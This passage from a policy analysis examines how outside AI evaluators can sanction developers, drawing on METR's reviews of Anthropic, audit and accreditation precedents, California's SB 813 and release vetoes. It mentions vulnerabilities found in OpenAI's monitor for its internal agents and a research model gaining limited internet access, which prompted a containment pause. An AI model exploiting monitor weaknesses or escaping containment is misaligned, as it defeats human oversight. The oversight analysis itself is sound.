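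Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. In that review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had obtained some corrections, but its only remaining sanction was to say that they had not changed its verdict.

The October review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That argument will get weaker if future models are more capable. The reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied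 only on the internal version of that report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access for the November assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other choices of analysis, and 1.4 when models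 from all developers are included. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This case called into question what Anthropic had told the public, though it was not strictly a failed evaluation. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Someone with access to both versions could show readers a difference in emphasis that they could not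 have found themselves.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy covers observed or expected acceleration, so it could reach this conclusion without accepting METR's view of the July models. The timing suggests that METR forced the admission, and METR's work may have influenced Anthropic's thinking about the rate of progress,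 but Anthropic's stated reason does not establish either.

In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also directly tested the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. As with Claude Opus 4, the public has only the developer's word that the correction worked.

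### Qualifying an opinion, refusing to sign and resigning

Financial auditors have standard ways to express dissatisfaction, and each gives readers different information. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalents, but could adopt the same distinctions.

| Signal | Meaning in a financial audit | A comparable case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified opinion | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The safeguards are adequate, except that nobody tested them in one language |
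| Adverse opinion | The accounts as a whole are misleading | The developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is wrong |
| Disclaimer of opinion, or refusal to sign | The auditor could not get enough evidence to judge | The developer withheld the version it plans to release |
| Resignation | The auditor will no longer act for the company | The developer gave the evaluator false records |

METR's May review loosely resembles an auditor's qualified opinion. METR accepted the conclusion about the model but rejected the developer's argument for it. An AI evaluator would do better to give two separate verdicts, one on whether the model is safe enough and one on whether the developer has shown that it is. Otherwise, a developer could quote the agreement and leave out the criticism.

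Refusing to sign is useful when a developer withholds access, because the evaluator only has to state what it asked for and didn't get, not prove that the model is dangerous. The refusal is most effective when a customer or a law requires a signed opinion. Otherwise the developer can release the model without one.

Resignation is harder to interpret. An evaluator might leave because the developer lied to it, or because the work was unprofitable. American rules reduce this problem for financial auditors. A listed company must report its auditor's departure within four business days, and the auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. No comparable general duty applies when an AI evaluator leaves, so the evaluator needs a contractual right to explain why it left. Resigning also ends the evaluator's access, so it should confirm its findings and secure its records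 first.

The closest evidence of how much such a signal could cost a developer comes from financial audits. *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (Kausar, Taffler and Tan, 2009) studied 845 American companies that had received their first going-concern warning, in which an auditor expresses serious doubt that a company can stay in business. In the year after the warning, these companies' shares underperformed those of similar companies by about 14%.

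If that effect carried over to a developer worth $500 billion, the loss would be $70 billion, far more than the fines in any of the three state laws on frontier AI, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Companies that receive these warnings are already in financial trouble, so some of the fall may reflect bad news that would have come out anyway. The warning is also not a formal adverse opinion, since the auditor may accept the accounts as fair. Finally, the losses built up over a year, while an evaluator may have only days before a release.

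Investors might also react differently to the content of the finding. A going-concern warning means that shareholders may lose their money, but a report that a model has dangerous capabilities also implies that the model is powerful. METR's November finding could have pleased an investor who wanted Anthropic to move quickly. Any harm to the company was more likely to come from the contrast between the finding and what its chief executive had been saying. On the day METR published, ABC News drew that contrast in the headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

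### Limits of publication

Redaction can leave the public with a conclusion it has little means of checking. In November Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Freedom to publish conclusions doesn't help an evaluator if the developer cancels the check before there is a result.

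Cotra argues that this reliance on private judgement is a particular problem because the science of loss-of-control risk is young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor's short verdict is useful because readers know roughly what tests are behind it. But two competent AI evaluators could disagree about the same evidence, so outsiders need to see their reasoning too. If a developer can't allow the reasoning to be published, a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and say publicly whether it agrees.

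The fear of losing access can also weaken a report before any formal redaction. METR, which is unusually open about this, says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of its pilot, including the silent exit, and made it selective about which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out such a claim is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons removes some of the competitive pressure that makes publicity damaging to a company. In November METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence that it would carry out a threat to publish.

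Some redactions protect the public. A report that explains how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would also show attackers how to do it, and the danger would be greatest if the developer had refused to fix the weakness. The evaluator can usually still state which model it tested, what kind of danger it found, how often the safeguard failed and what correction the developer refused to make, while withholding the prompts, the technical steps and the model's answers. Project Zero began a similar practice in 2025. Within about a week of reporting a security hole, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details.

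Announcing that a model failed can help attackers find the weakness, even if the announcement gives no details. If the model is already in use and its safeguard fails against a simple trick, the evaluator may do better to delay publication briefly and press the developer to restrict access. This reason for delay is much weaker if the developer has not yet released the model, because outsiders cannot yet attack it.

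## Withdrawing a certificate

Decertification is the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate already granted. It harms a developer only to the extent that other people rely on the certificate. Readers of a published finding must each decide what to do about it, but customers can partly make that decision in advance by requiring a certificate in their contracts. If the certifier then withdraws it, they can leave the supplier without having to judge the evidence themselves.

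### How a certifier takes a certificate back

Certifiers of management systems generally follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for certifiers. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks a company uses to run some part of its business, such as information security.

Under the standard's 2015 edition, the certifier first audits the company's documents and readiness, then how the system works in practice. The company has to correct any major nonconformity, a failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether the system can do its job. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier comes back at least once each calendar year.

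If a later audit finds problems, the certifier first asks the company to correct them. It suspends the certificate if the company's system persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or if the company won't allow the scheduled audits. The second ground would let a certifier punish an AI developer for refusing access.

A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the company fixes the problem, the certifier restores the certificate. Otherwise, the certifier withdraws it or narrows its scope to exclude the part that failed. After a withdrawal, the company must stop advertising itself as certified.

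The company can appeal. The certifier has to give the appeal to people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision, and it may not treat the company worse for appealing. Where a certificate is worth a lot of money, the contract should settle whether the suspension stands during the appeal. If filing an appeal lifts the suspension, the company can keep selling under the certificate for as long as it can prolong the appeal.

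### What the AI certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was published in December 2023 and sets duties for the company that holds the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for withdrawing a certificate, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI. Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the assurance firm Schellman.

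An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages risk, so withdrawing it suits failures of conduct much better than findings about a model's capabilities. A developer that finds its model gives useful help with pathogens may still meet the standard if it records the risk and follows its own procedure for accepting it. To have the certificate suspended, an evaluator would probably need to show that the developer skipped its risk assessment, ignored its own criteria or failed to correct a known fault.

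AIUC-1 is closer to a product test because it requires quarterly retesting of AI agents. But a developer can change the underlying model several times in a quarter, so a buyer should check whether the certificate covers the version now in use, how long a company has to fix a failed retest, and whether the certifier tells customers about the failure in the meantime. Withdrawing a certificate would directly hurt the company selling the agent. A frontier developer that only supplied the model would lose business later, and only if the seller switched to a competitor's model.

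An unreleased model usually has no certificate of its own to withdraw, and refusing to grant one stops the release only where the law requires a certificate to enter the market. Withdrawing a certificate also doesn't affect existing copies of a model whose weights are already public.

AI certification is too young to have a meaningful withdrawal rate. Even a company certified within weeks of ISO/IEC 42001's publication would reach the end of its three-year certificate only about now. Withdrawals are also hard for outsiders to count. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid, but it doesn't have to publish a list of withdrawals with reasons. A certificate withdrawn for bad conduct can therefore look much like one the company let lapse. Older schemes better show how often certifiers use this sanction.

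### How often certifiers withdraw

The longest-established comparisons are American colleges and hospitals, where a private body's approval is called "accreditation", which is roughly what ISO calls certification. *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers accredited schools of every kind, from universities to cosmetology colleges. An older GAO review, *School Accreditation*, counts terminations by seven accreditors of for-profit schools. The *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) covers health care and comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people.

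| Scheme | Period | Number accredited | Accreditation withdrawn or refused | Rate | Left voluntarily | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US colleges and other schools | October 2009 to March 2014 | 8,187 | 66 withdrawn | 0.8% | Not counted | GAO |
| For-profit schools, seven accreditors | Fiscal years 1985 to 1989 | Total unknown (1,880 accreditations granted) | 315 withdrawn | Unknown | Not counted | GAO |
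| Hospitals, Joint Commission | Fiscal year 2021 | 2,922 | 4 denials | 0.1% | 59 | CMS |
| Hospitals, DNV | Fiscal year 2021 | 392 | 13 denials | 3.3% | 5 | CMS |
| Home health agencies, three accreditors | Fiscal year 2021 | 4,184 | 81 denials | 1.9% | 376 | CMS |
| Surgery centres, four accreditors | Fiscal year 2021 | 1,693 | 75 denials | 4.4% | 144 | CMS |

Management-system standards are missing because ISO's annual survey counts valid certificates, not withdrawals.

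The health-care rows overstate how often a facility lost an accreditation it already had. Accreditors must deny a first-time applicant that fails an entire Medicare condition (a "condition-level deficiency"), and CMS does not separate these applicants from existing members. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, surveyed 35 hospitals for the first time that year, so between zero and four of its members lost accreditation. The year was also unusual because Covid had delayed many inspections, and hospital accreditors ended it with a backlog of 602.

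The college figures count actual withdrawals, which averaged about 0.18% of schools a year over four and a half years. Accreditors used milder sanctions much more often. They sanctioned 621 schools in all, about 8% of the total, and placed 328 on probation. Of the 66 schools that lost accreditation, 45 had already received at least one other sanction in the same period, so most terminations followed the kind of escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

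Accreditors vary widely around these averages. GAO found two that had each sanctioned fewer than 2% of their members and another that had sanctioned 41%. Half of the 38 accreditors issued no formal sanctions, though these were mostly small specialist bodies. The Center for American Progress's *Watching the Watchdogs* (2016) argues that accreditors' inconsistency makes it hard for colleges to know what each accreditor expects.

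Accreditors withdrew accreditation more often in the past. The seven accreditors in the 1980s withdrew it from about 63 for-profit schools a year, while all the accreditors in the later study withdrew it from a total of about 15 schools a year. The totals don't show whether accreditors had become more lenient, schools had improved, or the worst schools had already closed.

### Reading a low rate

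A certifier that withdraws only one certificate in a thousand may be deterring most violations with the threat of withdrawal. It may also be overlooking violations, or its weakest members may be resigning before it can expel them. In the last case, the sanction has worked on those members, but the withdrawal rate doesn't count them.

Hospitals that resign because they expect to fail could easily outnumber those that are expelled. The Joint Commission recorded 59 voluntary departures by hospitals and four denials. CMS doesn't break down the departures by reason, and a hospital may also leave because it is closing or because another accreditor charges less. But if one in ten of the 59 left because it expected to fail, that would be about six hospitals, more than the number of denials.

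Leaving an accreditor is easier for hospitals because state inspectors can certify them for Medicare directly, as they did for 18% of participating hospitals in 2021, and because they can move to a rival accreditor. An AI developer could likewise switch certifiers. A certifier can make this harder by requiring applicants to disclose earlier suspensions and resignations.

To tell the explanations apart, someone other than the certifier has to measure violations. CMS does this for a representative sample of hospitals through validation surveys. Within 60 days of an accreditor's full inspection, a state agency inspects the same hospital again, and CMS compares the two sets of findings. In 2019 the sample included 119 hospitals, 20 of them psychiatric.

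CMS has traditionally summarised the comparison as a disparity rate, the share of these second inspections in which the state found a serious deficiency that the accreditor should have caught but didn't. Suppose state inspectors visit 100 hospitals and find serious deficiencies in 20, and the accreditor had caught comparable ones in only eight of those. The accreditor missed 12, so the disparity rate is 12%. If that accreditor had also withdrawn almost no accreditations, the threat of withdrawal could not be the main reason it withdrew so few, because one hospital in five still had serious deficiencies.

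If the state had found serious deficiencies in only one or two hospitals, the accreditor would look much better, but this wouldn't prove that the threat was responsible, because careful hospitals might be more likely to seek accreditation. To find out whether weak members had left, the state would also need to inspect the hospitals that left. This is feasible in American health care because state agencies take over inspecting many of the facilities that leave accreditation but remain in Medicare.

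CMS suspended validation surveys in March 2020 and carried out none in fiscal year 2021, so the 2021 figures, including the four denials, can't be checked against independent inspections from the same year.

CMS has other evidence that some low rates reflect leniency. In accreditors' reports, it found cases where the accreditor had described a serious problem but graded it as minor, and it warned that this could create a "false low" in the number of denials. Accreditors have discretion in deciding what counts as serious, but they nearly always follow the rule once they have recorded a serious deficiency. Between 2017 and 2019, their average scores for denying first-time applicants with such deficiencies ranged from 95% to 99%.

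An AI certifier would have the same discretion. It could promise to suspend any certificate after a "critical" failure and then never grade a failure as critical. The standard should therefore define the threshold in terms the certifier can't easily adjust, such as a success rate for attacks on a safeguard. Someone outside the certifier should also regularly regrade a sample of its findings. CMS staff have this power over first-time surveys, where they can raise the grade of a deficiency and refuse the facility entry to Medicare.

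CMS's scorecard for accreditors shows how easily an overseer can measure the wrong thing. For years CMS graded accreditors on criteria such as whether their letters contained all the required information. Accreditors scored so well that CMS retired most of the measures. It later recognised that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance.

Public complaints are another independent source of information. PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress* notes that the number of CMS complaint surveys in hospitals rose from 1,294 in 2008 to 3,491 in 2019. Patients may have complained more readily, or CMS may have followed up more complaints, so the rise doesn't prove that care got worse. But these inspections can reveal violations that arise between an accreditor's visits, which may be up to three years apart.

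CMS is changing its validation method. Under a rule described in CMS (2026), observers watch the accreditor's inspectors at work, and an accreditor that performs poorly has to publish a plan of correction. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* explains that the new approach spares hospitals a second inspection. It probably costs less, and observers can see why an inspector missed something. But inspectors may be more careful while someone is watching, and a shared visit is a weaker check than a separate one. For AI certificates, a separate retest is better, at least to begin with. A public body could retest a random sample of certified systems within weeks, using attacks that the certifier had not chosen.

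The same rule limits a conflict of interest. MyChesCo's *CMS Expands Oversight of Healthcare Accreditors in Final Rule* reports that accreditors may no longer run practice inspections for facilities they accredit before the first inspection, or for 12 months after renewal. An evaluator that has sold a developer help preparing for AI certification would also find it awkward to declare a few months later that the developer should not have passed.

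College accreditation offers the clearest results from an independent measure. GAO used federal data on graduation, dropout, loan default and similar outcomes to test whether accreditors were more likely to put schools with poor outcomes on probation or terminate their accreditation. On average they were not, although regional accreditors were. Accreditors as a whole were more likely to act against schools with weak finances, and in 2012 they cited financial problems in 62% of terminations.

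College accreditors were not singling out the poor performers they had, so a shortage of poor schools can't fully explain the low termination rate. Accreditors told GAO that academic quality was difficult to oversee because it had few measurable indicators. The policy analyst Barmak Nassirian told Diverse Education that accreditors punish "whoever doesn't have enough money in the bank to fight back". In some of these cases accreditors may have been protecting students, since a college that runs out of money may close before they graduate. Even so, AI certifiers will face similar pressure to avoid sanctioning frontier developers, which have plenty of money for lawyers. If certifiers mostly suspend small companies over late paperwork, their withdrawal rate will be a poor guide to how they would treat a large developer with a dangerous model.

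### Who has to rely on the certificate

Losing accreditation is ruinous for many American colleges because the Department of Education then cuts off their access to federal student aid. Federal student aid, which students can use only at accredited schools, came to more than $136 billion in 2013.

That makes the sanction so severe that it is hard to use. In a later GAO review, some experts thought accreditors might hesitate to terminate a school because it would lose its students' aid. One accreditor's representative had earlier described being caught between policymakers, who think accreditors terminate too rarely, and the public in the affected region, who may find a termination too punitive. Accreditors also depend largely on fees from the schools they judge. In the earlier terms, raising the cost *C* to the developer can lower *e*, the chance that the evaluator acts. A certifier can instead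 suspend a certificate for a fixed period, or for one product only, without destroying the company.

Private buyers can also make the loss of a certificate matter. In late 2022 a certifier suspended the Marine Stewardship Council certificate of the Gulf of Maine lobster fishery over concerns about its compliance with protections for North Atlantic right whales. Whole Foods stopped buying lobster from the fishery. Its policy was to sell wild-caught seafood only if it was certified or had an acceptable rating from an independent programme, and the fishery had also lost its acceptable rating. Whole Foods had adopted this general rule years earlier, so it didn't have to weigh the evidence about whales.

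An AI customer can do the same through a contract clause. The clause should require the developer to report a suspension within a few days and let the customer stop using and paying for the product. Without those rights, a customer locked into a three-year agreement may have to keep paying after a suspension.

Losing a certificate could cost a developer a lot of money even if only a few customers insist on it. Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, 5% of it from contracts that require certification. If half of that business stopped during a six-month suspension, the developer would lose $250 million in revenue, though it might gain more than that by releasing a model ahead of a rival.

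Insurers could refuse to cover an uncertified system, or charge more for it. Either would give the withdrawal of a certificate some force, but perhaps not until the policy came up for renewal, unless the policy required the system to stay certified. The AI Underwriting Company is built around such a link and offers insurance alongside its standard. A certifier with a financial stake in the insurance loses money when a certified product causes harm, which gives it a reason to be strict that a certifier funded only by fees lacks. But it also has a reason to be lenient, because a customer it rejects pays no premiums. Insurance also works better for common, moderate losses than for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer.

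Lenders could make the certificate a condition of a loan, so that losing it counts as a default or raises the interest rate. This would matter most to a developer borrowing heavily to build data centres, and not much to one that can pay from its own cash. A lender may prefer to waive the condition if enforcing it would endanger repayment.

Courts could also use certificates. If a certificate helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits, withdrawing it would expose the developer to them. California considered creating such an arrangement.

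### California's SB 813, before and after

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The version of 26 March gave private certifiers much more power than the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March version, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

| | Bill of March 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
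|---|---|---|
| Name for the private body | Multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) | Independent verification organization (IVO) |
| Who designates it | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| What it gives a developer | A certificate | An assessment; the law creates no certificate |
| Effect in an injury lawsuit | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
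| Sanction against a model | The MRO must decertify a model that falls short | None |
| Sanction against the private body | The Attorney General may revoke its designation | The agency may suspend or terminate its designation |

Neither version forced developers to take part. In 2025 the legal protection was the reason to take part, and the threat of losing it would have given decertification its force. The law firm Pillsbury called the arrangement a "certification shield" and advised companies to include certification in their litigation and insurance planning.

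The strength of the sanction would have depended on how much liability the certificate removed. Suppose a developer would expect to pay $30 million a year in injury claims without a certificate, and a certificate would defeat 90% of those claims by value. Losing the certificate would then cost the developer $27 million a year. If the certificate defeated only 30%, losing it would cost $9 million a year.

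The bill also let the Attorney General revoke an MRO's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, so an MRO that learned of a danger would have had a reason to decertify the model before anyone got hurt. After harm had occurred, the same rule would have given the MRO a reason to understate it.

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO itself. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that certifying bodies would emerge with or without legislation, but would work much better with transparency, accountability and specific targets set by lawmakers. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could revise safety standards faster than a traditional agency. They also thought the scheme would encourage companies to comply.

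Opponents included business lobbies and consumer groups. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" had no clear meaning. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the shield itself. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good industry standard, and that injured people should not lose their case because of a bad MRO standard.

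The most serious difficulty, raised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, was that while a certificate lasted, the bill would have removed the reason that liability gives a company to keep looking for dangers. A business using a certified model might avoid investigating a problem so that nobody could accuse it of causing the harm intentionally. Competing MROs would also be tempted to lower their standards to win clients. The sanction would thus have depended on suspending an existing deterrent and threatening to restore it.

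Another problem was that the defence applied if the model had a certificate when the injury happened. A coalition of consumer and technology groups pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even if the MRO had already begun to decertify the model. The defence would also have covered injuries that happened during a slow appeal.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the committee then passed the bill by 10 votes to 0, but it stalled in the Appropriations Committee the following month.

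By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer contained the shield. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version that would have set up a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and an advanced one for developers that went well beyond it. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the advanced level because it gave careful developers a credible way to show what they had done. That level would also have been the closest remaining equivalent to a certificate that a developer could lose. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both levels.

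The committee's July amendments added the clause that makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this. The clause refers to an audit having been performed under an identified standard and doesn't mention the result. A developer could presumably cite an audit it passed, and an injured person could cite one the developer failed. The use of failed audits by injured people gives an adverse finding some force, but it also gives a developer worried about failing a reason not to order the audit.

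The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, still opposed the amended bill. It argued that state designation would give IVOs credibility with customers and courts, that the bill set too few minimum qualifications for them, and that it was unclear how a standard became "identified". It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits as protection against lawsuits, which would make the voluntary system compulsory in practice. If that happened, IVOs would gain some of the market power they now lack. The association asked for a clause preventing anyone from using the absence of an audit to establish negligence, but the final law does not include one.

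OpenAI, a member of the Business Software Alliance, supported the bill, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Anthropic endorsed it too. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* treats the companies' approval as grounds for suspicion. Their support is unsurprising, since the law can do little to them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The Assembly committee had a better argument for starting with a voluntary framework. It thought the main obstacle to compulsory audits in California was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and to what standard, and the law begins to supply those rules.

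The law's sanctions apply to auditors. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. The agency must consider factors including conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and material misrepresentations in audit reports. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits needed to comply with state law.

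These rules could make IVOs more honest, because an IVO that hid a failure would risk its designation, but they add very little to the consequences for the developer. A developer that fails an IVO's assessment loses no certificate and may keep selling the model. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report doesn't have to list the developers that failed.

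## Stopping a release

No private evaluator can halt the release of a frontier model today. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic held that version back, but the decision was Anthropic's. An evaluator could block a release only if the developer had granted it a veto by contract or the law required its approval. Developers more often publish a weaker commitment to stop themselves when a model becomes too dangerous.

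### A veto granted by contract

No frontier developer has publicly given an outside evaluator a binding veto. The closest arrangements give the power to a business partner or to the developer's own directors.

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of their most capable models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. An evaluator that the developer can replace is probably even easier to bypass than a joint board.

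OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the non-profit that controls the company, can require safeguards, including halting a release. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing its restructuring plan, cover this power. Both attorneys general therefore have grounds to object if the company overrides the committee. An evaluator has no vote on the committee, but its contract could let it report a serious finding to the committee directly.

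A developer could give an evaluator a contractual veto over a model's release, but the evaluator would have trouble enforcing it. If the developer released the model without the evaluator's written consent, a court would normally award damages only for the evaluator's own loss, which would be almost nothing because the people at risk are not parties to the contract. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce one far out of proportion to the likely loss. The evaluator's best remedy is an injunction, a court order forbidding the release, which it has to get before the launch. It would need advance notice of the date, a clause in which the developer accepts that damages would be inadequate, and money for lawyers.

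The developer could also end the contract the day after a bad result, so a usable veto would have to remain in force after termination for any model the evaluator had already begun testing.

An evaluator would have a stronger sanction if it controlled something the developer needs than if it could only sue. A cloud company could agree to host a new model only with the evaluator's consent, or the evaluator could hold one of the cryptographic keys that the developer's servers require before they load a model. A developer that runs its own servers could rebuild them to ignore the key, but it would have to do so deliberately and its engineers would know. Neither arrangement would stop a developer from publishing the weights, since anyone with access to the files can copy them.

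### Promises to halt

Most frontier developers make such promises in their safety frameworks. In each of these three, the company decides whether a model has become too dangerous, and the company can rewrite the rule.

| Framework | Promise | Who decides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group; a board committee can reverse the decision | OpenAI |
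| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level until a review finds the risk acceptable | A governance body inside Google | Google |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic's leadership | Anthropic's board |

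OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly disclose the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic went further by withdrawing the promise in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3 replaced this with the much narrower promise in the table. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, because the most capable models might then come from less careful companies. But the promise also weakened as competition grew, which is when an outsider would most want to rely on it.

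State law makes developers' promises somewhat firmer. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a civil penalty. It may still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An evaluator that accuses a developer of breaking its framework must therefore rely on the current version.

The developer also has considerable discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's policy did not require it to accept METR's view that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

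Companies sometimes pause their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

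The September pause lasted eleven days and was probably expensive, so it is good evidence that a frontier developer will accept some cost for safety. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could get the same result, because OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when to resume, and it stopped training and evaluation, not the sale of a product. The 35-second system suggests that engineering isn't the main obstacle to an outside veto for models on a developer's own servers, but the evaluator lacks the authority to order a stop.

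OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An evaluator with an adverse finding should deliver it in time for the first review, because the company may use the model internally for months before releasing it.

### How a private refusal blocks a medical device or a ship

In other industries private bodies do keep products off the market. The European Union's system for medical devices relies on notified bodies, which are mostly private companies that national authorities designate to assess products. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a refusal takes effect in these steps:

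1. The manufacturer works out the device's risk class. It can declare most of the simplest devices compliant itself, but an implant such as a pacemaker needs a notified body.
2. It applies to one notified body and must disclose any earlier refusal. It may not apply to a second body at the same time for the same assessment.
3. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical and clinical evidence.
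4. If the evidence is good enough, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. If not, it refuses and reports the refusal, so that authorities and other notified bodies can find out.
5. Without the certificate, the manufacturer can't lawfully put the CE mark on the device. Importers and distributors have to check for the mark, and national authorities can order an unmarked device off the market.

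The law forbids selling the device without a certificate, so the notified body doesn't have to prove in court that the device is dangerous or pursue anyone who sells it. *b*, the chance that others do their part, is high because importers and authorities have legal duties to act. After a refusal, a national authority can still allow a particular device onto its own market without the certificate if public health requires it.

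Ship classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, gained similar power from both the market and the law. They began by grading ships for insurers and now write technical rules, approve designs and inspect ships throughout their working lives. The SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires the ships it covers to meet a recognised society's structural and mechanical rules or equivalent national standards. Many governments also authorise societies to carry out the treaty's safety inspections and issue the certificates in the government's name.

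When a classification society's inspector finds a ship unfit to sail, the society must get the owner to correct the problem and inform the country where the ship is registered. If the owner refuses, the society should withdraw the certificate and immediately tell that country and, if the ship is abroad, the port authorities. The port can then detain the ship. The owner will usually have trouble with insurers too, because marine policies commonly require the ship to stay in class.

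A shipowner might try to switch to a more lenient classification society. Members of the main international association of these societies limit this by exchanging the ship's records, and the new society has to deal with overdue inspections and outstanding repairs. Device makers must disclose earlier refusals for the same reason. A private veto over AI models would need a similar rule, or a developer could keep applying until some evaluator approved its model.

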